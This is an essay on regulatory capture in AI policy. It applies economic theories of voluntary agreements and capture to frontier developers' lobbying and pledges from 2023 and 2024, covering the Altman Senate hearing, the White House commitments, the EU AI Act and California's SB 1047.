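# Government pressure on AI developers over safety and security, and how far companies shape the rules they follow

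## What regulatory capture is, and why governments bargain with the firms they regulate

The worry about regulatory capture in the AI industry is that a company will help write the test that decides whether its own model may be sold, and that the test will suit the company better than the public. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have pressed the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them, guard them and sometimes keep them off the market. The same companies lobby on the rules and draft parts of them, and since the summer of 2026 they have been writing the scale for rating how badly their own safeguards have failed. Some of this is work any sensible official would ask an expert to do, but some of it may be capture. People who study railways, airlines and banks have argued for decades about how to tell the difference, and much of what they worked out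 applies to AI.

### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Release* means making a model available to users outside the company, even if only to a chosen group such as a few dozen vetted banks.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as breaking into a hospital's network. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *pre-release testing*, a government body or other outsider evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases it.

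A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise to a government that no statute requires the company to make or keep. "Voluntary" describes only the legal position. A company may sign gladly or because it fears what will happen if it doesn't, and its motive matters a good deal to what the promise is worth.

### Why a government bargains at all

A government worried about an AI model often can't write a good rule for it alone. The developer trained the model, ran it for months and watched it fail, while officials know mostly what the developer has shown them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, firms that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. Officials who recognise how little they know turn for help to people who know more, and those people have a stake in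 what the rules say.

Legislation is also slow. In the United States, Congress must first pass a statute. An agency then usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and considers them before issuing a final version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI companies, describes a mismatch between standards that take years to update and AI capabilities that transform within months. It proposes relying on soft pressure from companies, customers, investors and insurers until formal requirements exist.

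Delay hurts both parties. A developer with a finished model and no clear permission to sell it loses revenue every week, and a rival may get to market first. Until its law is in place, the government has only the safeguards that the developer chose to add. Both could therefore gain from a deal, and economists have a fairly simple account of what that deal will look like.

### What a firm will agree to under the threat of a law

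The account comes from environmental policy. In the 1990s, polluting firms and their regulators began to sign voluntary agreements in place of rules, a change that Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, thought many people would find strange, "if not downright suspicious". Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, offered an explanation that needs no sudden outbreak of virtue. They modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain while a possible law hangs over both of them. The agreement can be cheaper than the law, because the firm gets to choose how it meets the goal and the government spends less on administration. But the firm comes to the table because of the threat. (The published version is Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.)

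An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that obeying a threatened rule would cost a firm 100, in whatever unit you like, and that the rule has a 0.3 chance of passing. Fighting it costs the firm 5, win or lose. A firm that refuses to bargain should therefore expect to lose

5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35.

So the firm will accept voluntary terms only if they cost it 35 or less. In general, this limit is the cost of fighting plus the probability of the rule times the cost of the rule.

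If the firm's lobbyists have already cut the probability to 0.1, the ceiling drops to 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The firm still signs an agreement and may comply with it fully, but the agreement is worth less than half as much as before.

The lobbying also weakens the government's position. Suppose the rule would bring 150 units of public benefit, and voluntary measures bring 2 units for each unit the firm spends, since the firm picks the most efficient ones. If the government waits for the law, it can expect 0.3 × 150 = 45 units of benefit, so it should refuse any deal that delivers less. After the lobbying, it can expect only 15, so the minimum it should accept falls to 15.

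| | Rule has a 0.3 chance | Lobbying cuts this to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm will spend on voluntary terms | 35 | 15 |
| Public benefit the government can expect by waiting | 45 | 15 |
| Least the firm must spend for the government to prefer a deal | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Public benefit from the best deal on offer | 70 | 30 |

In both columns, each party prefers the deal to no deal, so you can't learn much from seeing a minister and a chief executive sign an agreement together. To judge its terms, you have to know what the threat was and who had tried to influence it.

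If the government bargains hard enough to push the firm to its ceiling, cutting the probability of legislation from 0.3 to 0.1 saves the firm 20, so it would rationally spend up to 20 on lobbying to achieve that cut. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) builds this lobbying into the theory. In its model, politics determines both the threatened law and its chance of passing, so the firm bargains under a threat it helped set.

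A firm may also act before anyone asks it to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that, because organising for a law takes time and money, an industry can prevent a campaign by cleaning up enough that the further improvement from a law is no longer worth the effort to citizens. They also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell where the threat of regulation rose. They measured that threat by membership in conservation groups, which isn't ideal, since conservationists might also shame or boycott a factory, but the finding fits the theory. The public got cleaner air, but it may have lost a law that would have made the air cleaner still.

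Economists disagree about how well voluntary agreements work. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, objected that earlier papers treated them as a superior, low-cost tool, when they might be a weak one that governments use because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, found that agreements which raise costs and leave society worse off cannot be ruled out. Agreements with a whole industry also have a free-rider problem, because a company that stays out is spared legislation too but pays nothing towards the agreement.

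The models above need adjusting for AI because they assume that the threat is a bill in a legislature. An agency may already hold a power it can use without a vote, such as control over exports. The relevant probability is then the chance that officials will act, which can rise from near zero to near one in an afternoon. At a probability of 0.9, the firm in the example would accept terms costing up to 95. A company in that position has very little to bargain with apart from its knowledge of the AI model.

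### How an industry captures its regulator

So far the firm has only made a good bargain. Capture is supposed to be worse, and there are several accounts of how it happens.

The most famous account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. The usual view before him was that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, who note that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article). Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $3 each and gives the $30 million to five firms. No customer will spend a day fighting a $3 loss, but each firm stands to gain $6 million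 and will pay for a lobbyist. The small group wins because its gains are concentrated and everyone else's losses are spread thinly. Stigler's examples included occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. A licence to train large AI models could keep out new developers in the same way.

Stigler's account mostly leaves out what happens inside the agency. Laffont and Tirole (1991) model this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature doesn't. The agency sometimes learns them, and it can then report them or pretend it found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. If the truth would cost the firm money, the firm has a reason to reward the agency for silence, whether with cash or the prospect of a well-paid job later. An industry is therefore most powerful when it gains from the legislature's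 ignorance. The legislature's best defence in the model is to reduce how much the firm stands to gain from the agency's silence. The same concern applies to a government laboratory that tests AI models in private, since a developer could have a reason to reward it for keeping quiet about ways to jailbreak its model.

A regulator can also give in to an industry out of fear. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes models in which an official wants to serve the public but expects the industry to retaliate politically or legally if he tries.

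Bruce Yandle, another economist, observed in the 1980s that unlikely allies often support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had the money to back it. In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear dangerous models, and the bootleggers would be large developers who can afford a compliance department when smaller rivals can't. The comparison is useful, but a large developer's support for a rule doesn't show that the fears behind it are mistaken.

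Another form of regulatory capture is capture by information, an idea from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else in the proceeding. To look for this in American AI policy, Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical literature, their comments should have contained many citations.

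Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, public comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did this no more than other groups. Thirty-eight organisations of various types produced 55% of all self-citations. The study concludes that public comments alone give little support for the idea of information capture.

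The conclusion is fair but limited. The method counts citations, so it misses claims that companies base on their own unpublished experience, which is the most valuable knowledge a frontier developer has. The study also put trade associations in a separate category, though they usually speak for industry and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. And, as Tran and colleagues point out, companies have an enormous advantage in other channels, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

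James Kwak's version, *cultural capture*, is the hardest to pin down. Regulators come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that they serve the public by doing what the industry would like, so no bribes or threats are needed. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) describes similar routes to capture, through policymakers who share the social background of business elites and who depend on industry for data. Cultural capture is easy to imagine among AI officials, many of whom could have worked at the companies they oversee. It is also easy to allege, because the evidence is mostly the officials' state of mind.

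Benchmarks, sets of tasks on which an AI model gets a score, already function partly as rules. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how people use them to sort "safe" models from "unsafe" ones, until a benchmark becomes a standard in practice, though nobody enacted it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) analyses the incentive this creates. In its model, each test item has a weight, and a firm can spend effort to shift weight towards items on which its own AI does well. The firm gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the test's designers are easier to influence. It can get the same result without changing the weights afterwards, by influencing which dangers the test covers and when awkward questions are dropped.

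This theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't show that any particular company has manipulated a test. Manipulation is most worth looking for in tests that decide whether a company can sell its product, because companies have much more reason to manipulate those than tests that only appear in research papers.

### More regulation or less

In Stigler's account, a captured regulator protects an industry by keeping competitors out. Carpenter and Moss point out that most of the alarm in recent decades has instead been about what they call *corrosive capture*, in which firms get a rule weakened or get an agency to stop enforcing it. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

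Critics accuse AI companies that ask for licensing of trying to shut out competitors, and those that oppose it of gutting public protection. Either charge could be right, but a critic who makes both against the same company over the same bill needs to explain which interest the company was pursuing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture. It notes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage rather than seeking new ones. It also says that AI threatens other established groups, such as lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies, which might want to steer an AI regulator to protect themselves.

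### What would prove it

Some definitions of regulatory capture come close to counting every benefit to industry, which would make capture universal. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Read literally, that includes a company writing in to correct a typing error.

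Carpenter and Moss want much more. For them capture means that regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. To show it, you must

1. state what the public interest is, in a form that someone could argue against and show to be mistaken;
2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
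3. show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose that officials draft a test under which a model fails if experts can jailbreak it within ten hours. A developer asks for two hours, and the final version sets the limit at two hours. A critic who suspects capture has to explain what the test was for and why ten hours serves that purpose better. Perhaps no existing model survives ten hours, and officials realised they had accidentally drafted a ban. The critic also has to show that the developer's request caused the change, and that officials hadn't already reached two hours on their own. Even then, this is only one decision, and the definition refers to consistent or repeated ones.

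Scholars are this strict because well-known claims of capture have rested on weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. People have cited his letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission early on, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that an interested party predicted this. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band became another classic case, in which existing stations were blamed for the decision. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* reports that when Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record, they found essentially no evidence that the stations had applied improper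 pressure, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the refusal.

The underlying mistake is to infer capture from who gained. Any rule moves money around, so a researcher who looks for a winner will always find one.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in the New Rambler Review, calls this standard "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss more or less admit in a footnote that no case meets it without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the American agency that controlled entry to the airline business until its abolition, and even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that their test may miss real cases, but think false alarms are more common. That judgement is about the academic literature and needn't hold for a young industry whose dealings with government are mostly confidential. If the emails are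 secret, the third part of the test can't be met, whether or not anything improper took place. It is sensible to ask how many parts of the test the evidence meets, without taking a missing part as proof that no capture occurred.

The test applies just as strictly to cultural capture. On this view, a change in the intellectual climate that pleases an industry counts as capture only if firms set out to produce it for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

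### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. If a rule has public benefits of 100 and costs of 60, it leaves the public 40 better off. If industry influence destroys 25 of that gain, the public is still 15 better off than with no rule, and the capture is *weak*. If it destroys 50, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, and the capture is *strong*. The distinction depends only on the result, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry would still be weak capture if it left the public better off.

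Strong capture is a reason to scrap the rule or replace it along with the agency, while weak capture is a reason to repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that some weak capture is nearly universal and that the strong form is rare. Stigler's followers tended to conclude that captured rules should be abolished, which makes little sense if the complaint is that the industry has already had them weakened.

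### The case for asking the industry

There is a serious argument for close relations between regulators and firms. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that whether a particular relationship serves the public is a question to be settled by evidence rather than by name-calling. Regulators seem to agree that they need the help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

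Nolan McCarty, a political scientist whose chapter Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in a complex field even a perfectly public-spirited regulator must get specialised information from firms, which can exploit this reliance. The outcome will lean towards industry and look like capture, but it may still be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it alone. An AI safety test written with the developers' help may be worse than an ideal test but much better than one written by officials who don't know how the models work.

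I think a company's involvement in discussions about rules is not enough to show capture. In ordinary consultation, officials can check what the company tells them against another source, and they can say no. For example, officials can consult a company about how a jailbreak works, but letting it decide how much the jailbreak matters, with nobody able to question the answer, is much closer to capture. Even agencies that appear responsive may be keeping their independence. A study by Love of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues also cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. This is only limited reassurance, because other studies find that businesses have outsized influence on final rules.

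### Remedies

Governments can try to prevent capture by keeping regulators and firms apart, for example by giving officials less discretion, moving them to new posts every few years, or having one agency cover many industries. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Tripartism* (online 2018) that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm cooperate are often the same ones that let the firm corrupt the regulator, so a measure that blocks corruption tends to block cooperation too. An official newly transferred from an unrelated department, for instance, is hard to capture but probably knows too little about jailbreaks to help a firm deal with them.

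Their alternative is to include a public-interest group in the negotiations between the firm and the regulator. The group gets the information the agency has and the power to act if the agency won't. The firm and the regulator can still cooperate, but the group can see what they do. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. However, they did not want to eliminate all capture, because their analysis led them to the surprising conclusion that some forms are desirable.

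Critics doubt that the third seat would change much. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly and variously interest groups can exert influence. Somebody has to choose the group that fills the seat, and that choice is itself worth lobbying over. Daniel Schwarcz, in another of the chapters that Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that programmes of this sort need consumer representatives with a clear shared purpose, legitimacy and expertise. In AI, expertise is the most expensive of these to secure, because the people who have it can earn far more from the developers.

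Other proposals would give the government knowledge of its own. McCarty wants career paths for technical officials that don't run through the regulated industry. Kwak suggests outside academic advisers and official devil's advocates inside agencies. Models like Laffont and Tirole's imply that splitting oversight among several agencies would make it harder for a firm to strike a quiet deal with any one of them. But if McCarty is right that the main problem is a shortage of expertise, splitting oversight would leave each agency with less expertise and make it more dependent on the firms. The right remedy depends on whether capture comes from quiet deals or from a lack of expertise, and the two can look the same from outside.

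For tests, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an institution that would set standards for auditors, accredit them and fine them for serious violations. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a live test's questions, which damages the test because developers can then train their models on the answers, and publishing its procedure, which improves it. The procedure includes who wrote the questions, what their credentials are and how they checked for leaks. Independence from the companies whose models are being tested also improves a test. A government could therefore keep its test questions secret for good reasons and still tell the public which developers helped to write them.

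## 2023 and 2024: voluntary pledges, a licensing proposal and the first fights over binding rules

### A licence for the largest models

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a U.S. Senate subcommittee to make companies like his apply for a licence. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses what rules they would write. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records Altman's three proposals. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Each model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control. Independent experts would then check whether it had met the standard.

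Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Lindsey Graham asked whether the proposed agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman said that it clearly should. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. The main objection came from Christina Montgomery of IBM, who saw no need for a new agency. She accepted that some AI tools might need a licence, but preferred rules about particular uses of AI to rules about the models themselves.

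Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new regime. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people. The exchange was light-hearted, and there was little wrong with offering to recommend someone qualified. But in 2023 a large share of the people who understood these models worked for the companies that built them, so the first regulators might well have come from the firms they were supposed to license.

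### Who would the licence keep out?

Critics soon accused the large developers of wanting the licence to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team and later started a fund that invests in AI companies. He told an Australian newspaper that some large firms were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a Senate forum, he said that licensing would "pull up the ladder" behind the companies already at the top. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same accusation on social media in October 2023 and named Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun also had a stake in the debate, because Meta was giving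 its own models away and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so.

The large developers replied that small ones would be exempt. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Altman said at the hearing that few companies could afford to train frontier models and that the scrutiny should fall on OpenAI and its competitors, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*.

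This reply is stronger for some rivals than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million per model and applies to any model that costs at least $100 million to train. A start-up that spends $5 million on its model pays nothing for a licence. An established company that spends $1 billion adds 2% to its bill, while a challenger that spends $100 million, just enough to need a licence, adds 20%. The threshold protects the start-up while it stays small, but the burden is heaviest on the company trying to become the next OpenAI, the competitor an established firm has most reason to fear.

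Licensing creates a different problem for open-source developers, because an agency can revoke a licence to run a model on a company's own servers but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Meta could have afforded any licence, but the conditions might still have prohibited it from releasing models for download. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper partly written by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards for powerful models and discussed licensing them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded by arguing for openness and broad consultation.

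Ng wanted to regulate applications rather than technology. He compared a large model to a powerful electric motor, which could power a car or a weapon, and said it makes sense to regulate the weapon. He also wanted stricter rules for companies with more users, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face more demands than a research project with 100. This would also have burdened the big companies, but because of their number of users rather than the size of their models.

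Ng also thought that the danger used to justify licensing was tiny. He multiplied three guesses: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to catch or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means. The product is one in ten million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and raising each guess tenfold would increase the result a thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. If Ng's figure is right, a licence aimed at this risk does little except keep competitors out, but if the higher figure is right, the public might gain from the licence even though OpenAI gains as well.

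Ng accepted that some of the people who promote these fears are sincere. But a company can believe in a danger and still push for the rule that suits it best, so sincerity doesn't settle whether the licence would have been regulatory capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that some of the large companies' challengers were also asking the government to intervene.

Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". His reversal weakens the critics' claim that OpenAI wanted a licence as a barrier to entry, because the company had more competitors in 2025 and so more use for one. It also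 fits poorly with OpenAI's stated reason for the licence, that models would become more dangerous, since they were more capable by 2025. Another party was in power by then, and the threat of a strict law had largely gone. OpenAI has since called for a federal framework that avoids "entrenching incumbents", which is roughly what Ng had been asking for.

### What the companies promised the White House

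While Congress talked, the White House made a deal. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists:

1. test models by *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to whether a model can copy itself;
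2. work toward sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies;
3. protect the *weights* of unreleased models, the numbers that a developer obtains by training and that a thief could use to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. carry out research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
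8. build AI that helps with great challenges such as cancer and climate change.

A few of these promises are specific enough to check. The third includes giving access to the weights only to employees who need it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Others are very broad. The companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and almost any company could probably point to something it had done along those lines.

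The scope was also narrow. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. This excluded every product the public could already use, as well as any later model from a company that lagged behind. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording for them to cover models more powerful than each company's own best one. Apple joined in July 2024.

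The commitments came with no enforcement. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that some of them called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" something. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Donald Trump's administration later rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone, so they continue by their own terms.

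### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using what each had published about itself up to the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only where the company's own documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

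The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 out of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two points each out of a possible three. The other two companies must have scored one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. The abstract gives that average, but the results section wrongly gives 22.9%.

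Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points without making any models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also working against it, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard. All points also count equally, so a scheme to detect spies is worth as much as a programme that trains students to use AI.

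In other respects the method is harsh, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, since a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Larger companies also tend to publish more, which could explain part of their lead.

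The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored well because the commitments matched how they already did business. If so, the White House gave the leading companies a good deal of favourable publicity for promising what they already did. To find out whether the commitments had any effect, it would have needed a record of each company's practices in July 2023 and another from a later date. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to the later record, a public report from each company six months after it signs.

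### A duty to report and an invitation to test

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, for the first time, legally required frontier developers to report on their work to the government. Any company training a sufficiently large model had to report the training, its measures to protect the model's weights, and the results of its red-teaming. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make demands of companies for national security.

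The order defined "sufficiently large" by computation, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the individual sums that a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵

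operations and fall just short. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed could reach the main threshold in less than twelve days.

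Ng also objected to this, because the amount of computation is a poor indicator of what people will do with a model. One practical advantage is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The order only required companies to report information, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model the next day. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

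The Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. It would study what the models could do and suggest improvements to their safeguards, in collaboration with its British counterpart. By the end of the year the two institutes had tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

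The agreements were worth having. Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies shared non-public information about risks with the government, and credited only OpenAI and Anthropic, because of these agreements. But the announcement specified no result that would stop a release, and the institute had no power to block a release or compel other developers to take part. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill for access also has some reason to be lenient, whether or not the institute ever was.

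Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It continued testing models under agreements that later changed substantially.

### OpenAI and Mistral in Brussels

Companies lobbied in more detail over the AI Act, a binding law the European Union was writing, than over vague promises, which gave them little to dispute. The Act puts its strictest demands, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on "high-risk" systems, for example those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-3, which can screen job applicants but can also do many unrelated tasks. During 2022 lawmakers considered classifying such models as high-risk themselves.

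OpenAI objected in a seven-page paper that it sent to EU officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman's Senate testimony. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* and compared OpenAI's requests with what he called the final text, which was actually the European Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states. The last column of this table adds the Act as adopted in 2024.

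| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, heavier ones for the largest |
| Drop an amendment making AI text and images high-risk if they could pass for human work | No such amendment | No such amendment, but a duty to mark AI-generated content |
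| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting job descriptions | An exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions | A similar exemption, with limits |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goals. The table looks like a success for OpenAI, but it's hard to say how much was its doing, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for lighter duties too. There was a reasonable case for some of the requests. An AI that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check probably doesn't need the same controls as one that marks the exam. OpenAI also asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it, which a developer would want to do after discovering a jailbreak.

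How the result looks for OpenAI also depends on which version of the Act it is compared with. The company avoided the heavy burden of the 2022 amendments but ended up with duties that weren't in the 2021 draft. A critic who says that OpenAI weakened the Act has to explain why the amendments are the right baseline.

The paper does show a gap between OpenAI's public and private positions. In Washington, Altman asked for a licence that the government could revoke, but in Brussels his company had argued that its own safety measures were good enough to keep it out of the strict category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety work but refused to have it made a legal minimum. OpenAI might say that it always wanted special rules for the most powerful future models, and that GPT-3 wasn't one of them. That position is consistent,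 but it also suits OpenAI, because its existing products would be exempt from those rules.

The second fight began in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed to drop binding duties for foundation models and rely on codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France's position matched that of Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders. Mistral argued, much as Ng had, that the law should govern applications, and its supporters warned that heavy rules would leave Europe dependent on American AI.

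The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, including documentation and a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, but still far more than Mistral had used for any model it had released. The Act exempts smaller open-source models from some of the documentation duties. The duties took effect in August 2025.

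In February 2024, after the deal was done, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect a European alternative to the big American companies. The partnership doesn't prove that Mistral had misled anyone, since a start-up can want independence and still need another company's computers. But it complicates Ng and LeCun's account, in which big companies want strict rules and small ones suffer from them. Mistral, a small company with a former minister on its side, pushed for weaker rules, and Microsoft stood to benefit from them too.

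### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill with penalties for violations. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, so it did not apply to most start-ups. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million of damage.

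Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 and offered its support if Wiener changed the bill. It mainly objected to letting the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had happened. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like, so officials might force companies into bad practices. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them liable if a catastrophe followed, with the quality of the plan counting for or against them in court. In August Wiener amended the bill and publicly credited Anthropic with some of the changes.

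| Anthropic's request | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| No penalties for a poor safety plan before harm occurs | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to stop |
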